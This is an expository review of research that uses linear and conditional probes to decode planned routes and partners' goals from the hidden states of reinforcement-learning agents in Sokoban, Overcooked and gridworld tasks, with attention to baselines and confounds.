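Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent for about two billion steps, compared with 250 million for the agent that Bush's group studied, and tested their probes on a harder set of levels. Their local probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 per cent, and the probe for the agent's own directions scored 72.3 per cent. The probes for the next box and the next target scored 74.2 and 54.3 per cent, respectively.

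In both studies, the boxes' routes were easier to decode than the agent's, possibly because a bad push can make a level unsolvable, so the network has to plan pushes early. Walking between boxes is usually harmless, and there may be several equally good paths, so the network can work out the details later.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that the probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an ordinary training level takes 30 steps.

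This figure can be higher than the overall F1 because it measures only the share of actual moves that the probe predicted, and ignores the arrows it drew for pushes that never came. The probe also only had to mark the right direction on the right square, not predict that a push would happen in exactly 50 steps, and the mark could stay there until the agent arrived. The result shows that parts of the route are in place long before the agent carries them out, but not that the network represents when the agent will do so.

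For a smaller agent with a single layer and one pass per step, the probe predicted box directions with an F1 of 72.3 per cent on levels of medium difficulty. It was good at predicting the next few box movements but worse than the larger agent's probe at predicting later ones. The smaller agent also does worse on levels that need long-term planning, so its shorter decoded routes are what one would expect if the probe is picking up something related to planning.

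Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each step carries a small penalty, so this looks like a mistake. The F1 for decoded box routes was 51.1 per cent at the start of these circles, compared with 68.1 per cent at the same step number in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, against 0.60 points elsewhere.

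They argue that the agent circles to gain time when its plan is poor. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles, which supports this explanation. The boxes do not move during a circle, so circling is close to a natural version of the experiment in which Bush's group held the agent still.

The two groups agree that the network represents a route and improves it with computation, but they disagree about how it finds the route. Bush and colleagues see routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and think the agent has learned a form of search in two directions. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network compares several complete plans and picks the best, such as a stored value for each plan. They found none and conclude, with low confidence, that it does not make such comparisons. A network could improve a single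 route piece by piece without comparing two finished ones, and most of the decoding results are compatible with either account.

### Why the next actions can be harder to read

The probes predict the route well, but Bush and colleagues' global probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only modestly better than probes of the raw observation. This is probably because the state resembles a map with arrows on it, and a probe would have to follow the arrows from the agent's position to predict its actions. Even a simple version of this task is too hard for a linear probe.

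Suppose that the fork task has a second fork further on. The state stores the planned turn at each fork as +1 for left and −1 for right, and call these numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$. It also records which of the two forks the agent is about to reach. A linear probe for the next turn computes

$$\text{score} = u\,m_1 + v\,m_2 + b,$$

where $b$ can depend on which fork comes next, and predicts left if the score is positive.

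When the two planned turns differ, the plan is either (left, right) or (right, left). If the agent is about to reach the first fork, the score must be positive for (left, right) and negative for (right, left). This requires $u - v + b > 0$ and $-u + v + b < 0$, which is possible only if $u > v$. At the second fork, the signs must be reversed, which is possible only if $v > u$, so no single set of weights works at both forks.

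The best linear probe is right on seven of the eight combinations of plan and position. The problem is worse on a full Sokoban board, because the agent could be in many more places and each arrow matters only when the agent is near it. A local probe avoids this problem. If it is given $m_1$, it is always right about the first fork.

Bush and colleagues note that a decoded map often contains several planned paths, and that it may not be clear which one the agent will follow first. Each square also has only one label, so if the agent will cross a square twice, the map shows only the next crossing.

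They describe the result as falsifying the idea that the agent plans by storing a sequence of actions. That is a little too strong, since a linear probe can't rule out a sequence stored in a code too complicated for it to read. But the local probes found a strong linear signal for the route in the same cell state, so the map is better supported than the stored sequence.

Unlike later moves, the agent's next move must be decodable from the state, because the network's output layers use the state to choose it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that four channels of their agent's third layer represented this move at the end of each step. They combined simple readouts from all the squares and recovered the agent's choice with 77.9 per cent accuracy on medium-difficulty levels.

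### More powerful predictors, and agents that plan openly

A larger predictor might be able to follow a route that a linear probe can't. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a network with convolutional layers and a three-layer transformer to predict a Sokoban agent's next five actions. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right.

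They compared four kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out possible futures in a learned model of the game. The third was a DRC. The fourth, trained with IMPALA, had neither a recurrent state nor an explicit planner and showed no signs of planning. For each agent, one predictor received only the current board and action, and another also received the agent's internal state. For MuZero, the internal state was the sequence of moves it had explored most often.

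With 50,000 training examples, access to that sequence raised the accuracy for MuZero from 40 to 87 per cent. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83 to 97 per cent. Thinker showed a similar gain. Unsurprisingly, a written-out plan helps, though MuZero searches again at every step and can depart from the plan.

For the DRC, the internal state improved the predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the hidden state may contain plans, or that it may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The internal state of the IMPALA agent, which showed no sign of planning, also gave a moderate improvement, so at least some of the benefit for the DRC may have come from better features of the present board.

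Chung and colleagues also painted one randomly chosen empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. For the DRC and IMPALA agents, access to the internal state did not improve the prediction at all. They think the agents may have ignored the blue square because it was irrelevant to reward.

Differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that a DRC's state shows which squares the agent will visit. A local probe is given the part of the state for the square in question, while the larger predictor had to learn from 50,000 examples to find the blue square and look up the matching part of the state. The larger predictor also had to predict whether the agent would visit within five steps, and an arrow on a square does not show when the agent will arrive. This DRC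 had also trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as long as the one Bush and colleagues studied, so its routes may have been less developed.

Chung and colleagues also tried predicting behaviour without reading the agent's internal state. They trained a separate model of the game, ran the agent inside it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. When the model was accurate, this worked better for the DRC and IMPALA agents than reading the explicit plans of MuZero and Thinker. When they made the model smaller or the game less predictable, action prediction generally lost more accuracy with simulation than with plan reading. Simulating an agent may therefore work better than probing it for someone who only wants to know where it will go.

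### A forager with a flat state

Sokoban is an unusually favourable setting for probes because, as *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* acknowledges, the grid-shaped state of a DRC is especially well suited to a game played on a grid with local rules. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent without this advantage, whose state was a flat list of 512 numbers. Its network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with no separate cell state.

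The agent moved around ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares, and could see only a 9 × 11 window around itself. It had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and each episode had a new map. Unlike an agent playing Sokoban, it could not see most of the places it might go next, so it had to remember them. Early in an episode, it explored in loops that returned to the starting point. Later it moved more directly between places where it had found food.

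The linear probes predict displacement, the distance between the agent's present position and its position some number of steps in the past or future. They use ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights. The investigators trained the probes on the first 75 per cent of each episode and tested them on the rest. They compared the root-mean-square error (RMSE) with a baseline derived from the average displacement.

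In a later article about the study, with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that the probes predicted the agent's position with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They call this a strong indicator of planning and note that the training objective did not require it.

The agent's current position could explain part of the result more simply. An agent near the eastern edge of the map cannot go much further east, so its next large movement will probably be to the west. A probe can therefore predict some of the route from the agent's current position alone. In some versions of the experiment, training explicitly rewarded the network for tracking that position, which makes it easy to decode from the hidden state.

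The effect can be large. Suppose the agent's east–west position has a mean of 0 and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and its position far in the future is unrelated to its current position $x$. The average displacement is 0, and always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2$. Predicting a displacement of $-x$, which means guessing that the agent will be in the middle of the map, gives an error of only $\sigma^2$. This lowers the RMSE by 29 per cent without using any information about where the agent intends to go.

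Over shorter periods, other factors also make the route easier to predict. The agents were asleep, and so unable to move, for about 26 per cent of their steps. The training and test portions came from the same episode and therefore the same map, so a probe could learn the agent's regular paths between food patches.

The GRU's state could still contain a plan. A better test would compare the probe with a baseline probe that receives the agent's current position, its recent movements and whether it is asleep. If the probe on the full state predicted the agent's position 100 steps ahead much more accurately than this baseline, the case for a stored destination would be considerably stronger.

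## Can one agent's hidden state reveal another agent's hidden goal?

There is less evidence that an agent's recurrent state reveals another agent's goal than that it reveals the agent's own route. The most detailed study used networks without memory, and the most direct test on a recurrent agent is a small experiment described in a blog post. One large advantage of probing for another agent's goal is that the experimenter can choose that goal.

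### Goals set by a coin flip

In a two-agent version of the fork task, a walker goes down the corridor while an observer watches. Before each episode, the experimenter flips a coin to give the walker a private goal, "left" or "right". The observer's network never receives the result. The probe has to predict the walker's goal from the observer's state. (All fork-task numbers in this section are illustrative.)

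The walker's assigned goal is fixed from step 0, unlike its future route. Because a coin flip decides the goal, it is independent of the map, the starting positions and the walker's identity. A probe can therefore beat 50 per cent at step 0 only by luck, so a high score there would indicate a fault, such as a program that feeds the walker's goal to the observer by mistake.

The experimenter can also run each episode twice, with the same starting conditions and random numbers but opposite goals. A probe cannot tell the two goals apart until the walker behaves differently in the two runs.

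Suppose that the walker makes one small sidestep per step, towards its goal's side with probability 0.7 and towards the other side with probability 0.3, and returns to the middle each time. After $L$ sidesteps to the left and $R$ to the right, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the goal is "left":

$$\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{L-R}.$$

After three sidesteps to the left and one to the right, the odds are about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84 per cent. The observer needs to store only the difference $L-R$, which a linear probe could read. The table gives the highest average accuracy that any probe of the observer's state could achieve.

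| Sidesteps seen | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy (%) | 50 | 70 | 78 | 84 | 87 | 90 |

The walker's goal is fixed throughout, and the ceiling rises only because the observer has seen more.

The latest sidestep alone never gives a score above 70 per cent, so any higher score depends on memory of earlier ones. If the sidesteps added up and the walker drifted across the corridor, its current position would show their total and memory would add nothing.

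### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which three agents have to spread out over three landmarks. The reward is highest when each landmark has an agent close to it and the agents don't collide. Nobody assigns the landmarks, so the agents have to work out which landmark each will go to.

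The researchers used MADDPG, a method that trains each agent with information about all the agents but lets it act only on its own observation. After 100,000 training episodes, they froze the networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they then trained a separate linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode.

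Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units. Probes of the first layer identified the other agents' final landmarks with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Probes of the second layer and of the observation did worse, and probes of the agent's actions performed close to chance. The journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), uses four-fold cross-validation and reports 55 to 80 per cent accuracy for the first layer.

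These networks were feedforward. Each decision depended on a single observation of 14 numbers, which included the other agents' positions but not their velocities. The network could therefore only estimate from the agents' current positions whether a neighbour was approaching a landmark or leaving it. A recurrent network could compare successive positions. The study is a precedent for probing recurrent agents, but it provides no evidence about what their states contain.

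The first layer depends only on the observation, so it can't add information, but it can put that information in a more convenient form. The journal version suggests that the probes did better than chance at the first step because each agent tends to go to the closest landmark. A linear probe cannot work out distances from raw coordinates, but a hidden layer can do part of that calculation. A comparison with an untrained layer of the same size would help show how much of the improvement came from training.

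The observer's own plan may also explain some of the probes' accuracy. When all three agents end up at different landmarks, knowing the observer's destination rules out one landmark for each of the others. A probe that could read only the observer's destination would then be right half the time, which is the bottom of the 50 to 70 per cent range. The probes did predict an agent's own destination better than the others'. Choosing each agent's goal independently at random would remove this clue.

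Accuracy stayed below 100 per cent even at the last steps. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* offers a sensible explanation: an agent needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, but not which of the other two agents will take which of the other landmarks. Probing for whether another agent is heading for the agent's own landmark might therefore have been a better test of whether the agents modelled each other.

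### The agent that always went to landmark 3

The first probes that Matiisen and colleagues trained had scored much higher, but those scores were misleading because each agent had developed a favourite landmark under standard training. In one training run, the three agents covered all three landmarks in 48 per cent of episodes. Agent 3 ended at landmark 3 in 99 per cent of those episodes, and agents 1 and 2 went to their favourites in 74 and 75 per cent.

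Someone who always guessed each agent's favourite landmark would have been right about 83 per cent of the time on average, without looking at any activations. This majority-class problem is easy to miss because the three landmarks are equally common when the results for all the agents are pooled, and the imbalance appears only when each agent is examined separately.

The solution was to shuffle the order of the agents in every training episode. The order determines where each agent's data appear in the others' observations, so shuffling stopped a network from relying on a rule such as "the second agent in the list goes to landmark 2". The 50 to 70 per cent figure comes from agents trained this way. The journal version attributes the slightly above-chance scores of the observation and action probes to preferences that remained despite the shuffling.

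The favourite landmarks also cast doubt on how much the original agents attended to each other. Matiisen and colleagues paired each original agent with two scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. Agent 3 and its partners covered all the landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5 per cent when landmark 1 was free and 2 per cent when landmark 2 was free. If agent 3 had been tracking where its partners were heading and acting on it, it should have done far better in the last two cases. With shuffled training, the average success rate with scripted partners rose from 31 to 40 per cent.

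The scripted partners are also close to what a clean probing experiment needs, because the experimenter chooses their goals, could randomise them in every episode, and knows that the observer's behaviour cannot change them. In the decoding experiments, by contrast, the label was where the other agent ended up, which depended partly on the observer's actions.

### Three corridors and a recurrent observer

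The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) uses assigned goals and a recurrent network. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and must reach goals at the top, at the ends of the left, centre and right corridors. At the start of each episode, each agent receives its own goal but no information about the other's. If both enter the same bottleneck at once, they collide and receive a penalty, so each agent benefits from anticipating where the other is going.

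The agents were modified DRC(3,3) networks whose state kept the layout of the grid. Cao recorded episodes in which the agents acted greedily and trained logistic regression probes on one agent's cell state to predict the other's corridor. Macro F1 rose from 0.344 at step 0 to 0.903 at step 5, and accuracy at step 4 was 75.5 per cent.

The score at step 0 is at chance, about 0.33 with three equally common corridors, as expected for a randomised goal. It also shows no sign of the exclusion clue from the landmark task. If the two agents' goals always differed, a probe could have used the observer's own goal to rule out one corridor and been right half the time before anyone moved. Either Cao drew the goals independently, or the probe could not use the observer's own goal at step 0.

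The score at step 5 is harder to interpret. The grid is seven squares tall, so a partner that has walked straight up for five steps is one row from the top, well past the point where it had to pick a corridor, and its choice is visible on the board. A probe would do very well even if the convolutional network only copied the partner's position into its state. The post reports no score for a probe of the observation to compare against.

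The timing fits this explanation, since one would expect a rise from about 75 to 90 per cent in a single step if many partners were entering their corridors around then. The rise would also fit an observer that was combining several weak clues, so the curve alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The early steps are the informative ones, because the partner is still in the shared area at the bottom and its position is ambiguous. If a probe did better at those steps than someone who could see only the current board, the hidden state would have to contain information about the partner's earlier moves.

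Even then, the result would only be about decoding. When Cao added the probe's direction for a corridor to the observer's state during an episode, the observer's longer-term behaviour did not change.

### Two agents with one network

Both of Cao's agents used the same network weights, a common way to reduce the computation needed for training. Cao calls this a massive confound, because the decoded intent might be an artefact of the shared weights rather than an inference from observation.

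This is partly right. The two agents had the same weights but separate recurrent states. The weights do not change between test episodes, so they can't carry the result of this episode's random draw. Unless the program mixed up the two agents' states, the observer's state could contain information about its partner's goal only if the observer had seen the partner act. The chance-level score at step 0 supports this.

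When agents share weights, the partner behaves exactly as the observer would in its place, so the observer can predict the partner's route by reusing the calculations that choose its own. A successful probe would still show that the observer predicts another agent, but that prediction might fail with any partner that behaves differently. Jointly trained agents can also develop private habits, such as a small early step that gives away the goal, and the probe may depend on those habits. Separate networks would make the observer less likely to predict its partner exactly by reusing its own calculations, but they would not prevent private habits, since agents that train together can still adapt to each other.

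A better test would freeze the observer and the probe, then pair the observer with partners from a different training run or scripted walkers with random goals. If the probe's accuracy fell to chance, its earlier success had depended on the original partner's habits. If the accuracy stayed about the same, the observer's state would have to respond to something more general about how agents move towards goals.

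### Partners from outside the training run

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used separately trained partners. Their agents had a GRU with 128 hidden units and played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. The researchers set the partner's speed at preparing ingredients and its speed at serving. The agent could not see these speeds, but it could decide which job the partner did.

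The partner's speeds are abilities rather than goals, but the probing problem is otherwise very similar because the experimenter sets a hidden property of the partner and the agent has to infer it from behaviour. For each step $t$, Mon-Williams and colleagues averaged the hidden states up to $t$ and trained linear probes to predict each of the partner's speeds. The probes did no better than probes trained on random noise at the start, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on.

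Comparing differently trained agents is more informative. The main agent trained with many partners, a second trained with only one, and a third trained with many but could not choose their jobs. Probe accuracy was highest for the main agent and lowest for the third. The researchers conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can use the information.

But accuracy also rose during the episode for the agent trained with only one partner, which did not need to learn how partners differ. A fast partner fills the pot sooner, and any network that tracks the state of the kitchen may encode this difference. The best evidence for learned partner modelling is therefore the gap between the main agent and the single-partner agent, not the main agent's score alone. The random-noise baseline is too weak to distinguish partner modelling from tracking the kitchen.

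The low score of the agent without influence may also have a simpler cause. Its partner apparently changed jobs only once, halfway through, so until then the agent would have had no evidence of how fast the partner was at the other job. The probes' test episodes also used combinations of speeds that had appeared in their training episodes, so the scores don't show how well the probes would work for a partner with a new combination.

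In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one with the opposite strengths. In a two-dimensional projection, the average hidden states moved towards those from episodes with the second type of partner. The same design would work for goals. If the experimenter secretly changed the partner's goal, a probe's prediction should change only after the partner's behaviour did.

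In many cooperative tasks, a recurrent network gains little by storing information about its partner. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios and found that memory was necessary for high returns in only 43 per cent of them. Memory did help in Simple Spread, a version of the landmark task, so that task is a reasonable place to repeat Matiisen and colleagues' experiment with recurrent networks. However, an agent may use memory to track the environment rather than its partners.

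Designers can train a hidden state to carry this information directly. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, gave their agents a separate recurrent module and trained it to predict the partner's location and future actions. They hid the agents' orientation from this module so it could not rely on which way the partner was facing. In their main test, each agent saw only a 7 × 7 window, and the partner often left it.

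When Yang and colleagues blocked the module's output, the agent's action probabilities changed little while the partner was in view, more after the partner had gone out of sight, when a memory of it should matter most, and less again after a long absence. But since the training objective required these predictions, the result does not show that ordinary reward training would produce them. Periods when the partner is out of view would be useful in a probing experiment, because its position cannot then reveal its corridor.

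### A model that only watches

Reward may not be necessary. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) used as the observer a six-layer transformer trained on recordings of expert agents. The experts moved around a 7 × 7 grid and visited coloured squares in a set order. Each task had three subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit one after the other. The recordings contained what the experts saw and did, but no rewards or subgoal labels.

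The researchers trained linear probes to predict the expert's current subgoal from the vector each transformer layer passes to the next. As the model saw more of the expert's moves, the probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal. Accuracy rose across layers from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent near the middle of the network.

An accuracy of 50 per cent is twice what random guessing among the four possible subgoals would give, but a probe could reach it on the second and third subgoals using only the subgoal the expert had just finished. In the list of 16 training tasks, only two different subgoals ever follow any given one. After "0–1", for example, the next is always "4–5" or "6–7".

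The baseline would be right a quarter of the time on the first subgoal. Its overall accuracy would be about 42 per cent if the three stages were equally long, the tasks were equally common, and the probe's data came from the same tasks. The probe's 50 per cent accuracy is only modestly better. The probability on the correct subgoal also grows as the expert moves, which is stronger evidence that the model infers subgoals from behaviour. Choosing every subgoal independently at random would have made the probe's accuracy much easier to interpret.

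Kobayashi and colleagues also probed models at several points in training, from 16,000 to 256,000 steps. Probes near the output layer became less accurate once models had trained for more than 100,000 steps. Yet longer training generally made the models easier to steer towards a chosen subgoal with a small controller added to their middle layers. The drop in accuracy near the output is therefore weak evidence that the models no longer represented the subgoals.

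One possible reason is that the last layer only has to supply the next prediction, so training may remove information there that earlier layers still hold. Similarly, in the landmark agents, the other agents' destinations were easier to read from the first hidden layer than from the second. In an LSTM, $h$ is closer to the output than $c$, so an investigator who tracked only $h$ through training might find a partner's goal becoming harder to read even though it remained readable in $c$.

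## Could the intention be read from what is already visible?

In the three-corridor experiment, the partner's position on the board may have revealed its goal. An agent's own movements can reveal its route in the same way. An agent that is about to turn left is often already a little left of centre, facing left or slowing down for the turn. A probe can therefore predict the turn from the hidden state of any network that tracks position, heading and speed, whether or not that state also encodes a chosen route.

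### An agent that drifts

Suppose the agent in the fork task tends to drift towards the side on which it will later turn. (All fork-task numbers in this section are illustrative.) At step 6, the investigator fits one probe to the recurrent state and another to the agent's position across the corridor, then tests both on the same 300 episodes. Half of the episodes end on each side, so the majority-class rate is 50 per cent. The state probe reaches 82 per cent accuracy, only two percentage points more than the 80 per cent reached from position alone.

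| Position at step 6 | Episodes | Turn left | Turn right | Position probe correct | State probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | 120 | 105 | 15 | 105 | 105 |
| Centre | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Right of centre | 120 | 15 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| All | 300 | 150 | 150 | 240 | 246 |

The two probes disagree in 30 episodes, all of them in the centre row. The state probe is right in 18 of these and the position probe in 12. If the probes were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

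A probe's result can look strong or weak depending on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe for a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. It scores the probe by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe beat a classifier based on word counts by 0.11, but it beat a predictor fitted to the model's own output uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The paper recommends making it standard practice to compare a probe with fitted baselines on the same test cases.

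Random-label controls would not expose the problem in the fork task. They measure how much a probe can learn by itself, whereas position is a real clue to the route.

### The history sets the limit

Position is only one of the visible clues, and an investigator could go on adding others, such as heading, speed and earlier sidesteps. Information theory gives a limit that covers all of them at once. The mutual information between the route $Y$ and some other variable $X$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

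$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits. With two equally likely routes, a variable that determines the route provides 1 bit of information about it, while a variable that makes one route or the other 80 per cent likely in each episode provides 0.28 bits.

Let $S$ be the recurrent state and $E$ the history, meaning every observation and past action that the network has received. The chain rule splits the information that they supply together in two ways:

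$$I(Y;E,S) = I(Y;E) + I(Y;S \mid E) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;E \mid S).$$

A network with fixed weights and a fixed starting state computes $S$ from $E$. Someone who knows $E$ could therefore work out $S$ and would learn nothing new from seeing it, so $I(Y;S \mid E) = 0$. Rearranging gives

$$I(Y;S) = I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid S) \le I(Y;E),$$

because conditional information is never negative. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied it to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They concluded that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. An LSTM may do worse than equality, since it can forget.

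Because of the inequality, beating an observation baseline means something different from beating a history baseline. The state can contain more information about the route than the current observation does, because it can preserve what the agent saw earlier. A state probe that beats an observation baseline is therefore evidence of memory, or of a useful transformation of the current view. But no probe of the state can beat a perfect predictor that has the whole history. If a probe beats a history baseline, that baseline did not use all the information in the history, and the result shows only that the information is easier to read from the state.

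The derivation fails if the network receives something that $E$ leaves out. Suppose the program feeds the network a random number at step 1, and the agent walks straight to the fork and turns left if the number was positive. All histories are the same up to the fork, so no history baseline can beat 50 per cent, but a probe could read the number from the state and score 100 per cent. Noise added inside the network, or a private goal that the investigator omits from the history, could have the same effect. Once $E$ includes these inputs, the inequality holds again.

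The history determines the hidden state even when the agent selects actions at random. The random draw that picks a sidestep can affect the state only through the sidestep itself or what the agent sees afterwards, and both are part of the history. So if an agent has no private inputs, any intention that a probe can find in its state can also be found in a complete record of the episode, though the record may be much harder to interpret.

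### Information that is hard to use

Mutual information takes no account of how much work it takes to extract a prediction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* illustrates the problem with encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. The 2020 paper, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, notes that such messages contain plenty of information in the ordinary sense, though they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. It therefore defines information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all logistic regressions:

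$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $X$. By this measure, computation can create information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold.

In the fork task with two signs, for example, the first sign is $m_1 = +1$ for left and −1 for right. The second is $m_2 = +1$ if the first sign keeps its meaning and −1 if it is reversed. The correct turn is the product $m_1 m_2$. If all four combinations are equally common, the two signs together supply 1 bit about the turn, but logistic regression on $m_1$ and $m_2$ can do no better than give each side a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0. If the LSTM has multiplied the signs and stored the product, logistic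 regression on its state can use the full bit.

In this case, the state probe beats the history baseline by a wide margin because the network has already multiplied the signs. Its state contains no information that is missing from the history. A baseline with a small hidden layer could also learn to multiply the signs, and this would close the gap.

To test whether the state makes the route easier to read, an investigator should give the baseline matched capacity by using the same kind of probe and the same training episodes, and choosing the penalty separately for each input. To measure how much information about the route there is to find, the investigator should instead use the strongest history baseline available, such as a second recurrent network trained to predict the route from complete histories.

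Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts both kinds of reference point on one scale. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the score it can reach from the full input. A probe's result is then the share of the gap that it covers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For the drifting agent, the floor is 80 per cent and the probe scores 82. The probe has recovered half of what was available beyond position if the best history predictor reaches 84 per cent, but only a tenth if that predictor reaches 100 per cent. As Garg points out, underestimating the ceiling inflates the share, so a badly trained history baseline makes the probe look better than it is.

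Garg applied this test to published probes of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Each move can flip some of the opponent's discs, so a disc's colour may no longer match the player who placed it. A baseline that used a record of who had placed each disc, without computing the flips, predicted the contents of the squares with 80 per cent accuracy. A published linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty had scored only 74 per cent.

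When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99 per cent, against a baseline of 81 per cent. The moves fully determine the board, so the network could not have contained any information about the board that was absent from them. This second comparison is still good evidence that the network computed the effect of the flips, which is more interesting than storing who placed which disc.

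### Holding the visible clues fixed

The investigator can score the probe only among episodes in which the agent is at the same position, rather than comparing whole-sample scores. In the centre row of the table, position does not predict the turn, and the state probe is right in 36 of 60 episodes. This 60 per cent can be compared directly with the 50 per cent expected by chance, though the standard error is over 6 points. With 600 central episodes, the standard error would fall to 2 points, and the same score would be convincing.

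If the probe scores well among episodes with matched positions, position can't explain the result, but heading or speed still could. The investigator can match on those too, though this leaves fewer episodes in each group. Wide position bands can also let position affect the score, since an agent near the left edge of the "centre" band may still be more likely to go left. A poor score may not hold for other episodes, because agents still in the centre at step 6 may not have settled on a side yet.

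Another option is to redesign the environment so that position cannot vary. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), mice ran on a ball to move through a virtual T-maze, and the software ignored their sideways running until they reached the junction, so on trials with the same cues, each mouse saw the same scene along the whole stem. Even so, the direction the mice ran on the ball began to depend on their choice soon after the final cue appeared. A simulated corridor that ignores sidesteps would have the same weakness if the network receives its past actions as input.

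Past moves can reveal an intention as much as present ones. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (2023) reviews work on splitter cells, neurons in the rodent hippocampus that fire differently on a shared stretch of maze depending on the animal's route. Researchers first reported them in rats that had to alternate between left and right. A rat that has just come from the left will normally go right next, so a cell that responds to where the rat has been also predicts where it will go. A plus-shaped maze with two starting points and two destinations lets researchers separate the effect of where the rat has been from the effect of where it is going, by comparing routes that begin at the same place and end at different ones.

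Conditional information gives a more general way to account for visible clues. The quantity $I(Y;S \mid O)$ is the information that the state adds about the route for someone who already has the current observation $O$. To estimate it, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline and the representation together and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. With the observation as the baseline, the result is

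$$\text{Perf}([O;S]) - \text{Perf}([O;0]),$$

where Perf is the probe's performance on test data. Using log loss as the measure, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, gives an estimate of the extra usable information.

Subtracting the observation baseline's score from the state probe's score can understate what the state adds. Suppose that another agent's state has lost its position but contains a hazy memory of a sign. The memory indicates the correct turn in 82 per cent of episodes and position does so in 80 per cent, and for a given route their errors are independent. The memory supplies 0.32 bits and position 0.28, so subtraction gives only 0.04. But when the two clues agree, they are correct 95 per cent of the time. Together they supply 0.49 bits, so the state adds 0.21 bits to what position already provides.

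Accuracy would reflect little of this contribution, because when the two clues disagree, the best guess is to follow the memory, which is slightly more reliable. The combined probe therefore scores 82 per cent, only 2 points more than position alone.

Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers. They probed each layer for parts of speech, using the identity of the word as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score left 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, so the second layer seemed to have lost some grammatical information. Conditional probing gave a smaller drop, from 0.22 to 0.20 bits, which means that much of the apparent loss was in information the word itself already supplied.

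Conditional probing can only account for variables the investigator includes. *Early Spatial and Contextual Coding Deficits in Hippocampal CA1 Precede Performance Decline* (2026), for example, tests for splitter cells with a model that contains both the animal's turn and its running speed. This controls for speed, but a difference in posture could still produce the firing pattern of a splitter cell.

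### Pairs that look the same

Comparing pairs of episodes with identical observations but different hidden goals removes the need to list every visible clue to the goal. In the fork task, the experimenter gives the agent a private goal, left in one episode and right in its twin. The investigator keeps only pairs in which the agent made the same moves and had the same view at every step so far. The score is the share of pairs in which the probe gives "left" a higher probability in the left-goal episode than in its twin, and chance is 50 per cent.

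Nothing visible, past or present, distinguishes the twins, so a high score means the state contains information from the private goal. That information may be just a stored copy of the instruction. Enough pairs may also be hard to find, because an agent that drifts towards its goal rarely behaves identically under two different goals. The program could force the same moves on both twins, but this may put the network into states that never occur when the agent moves freely.

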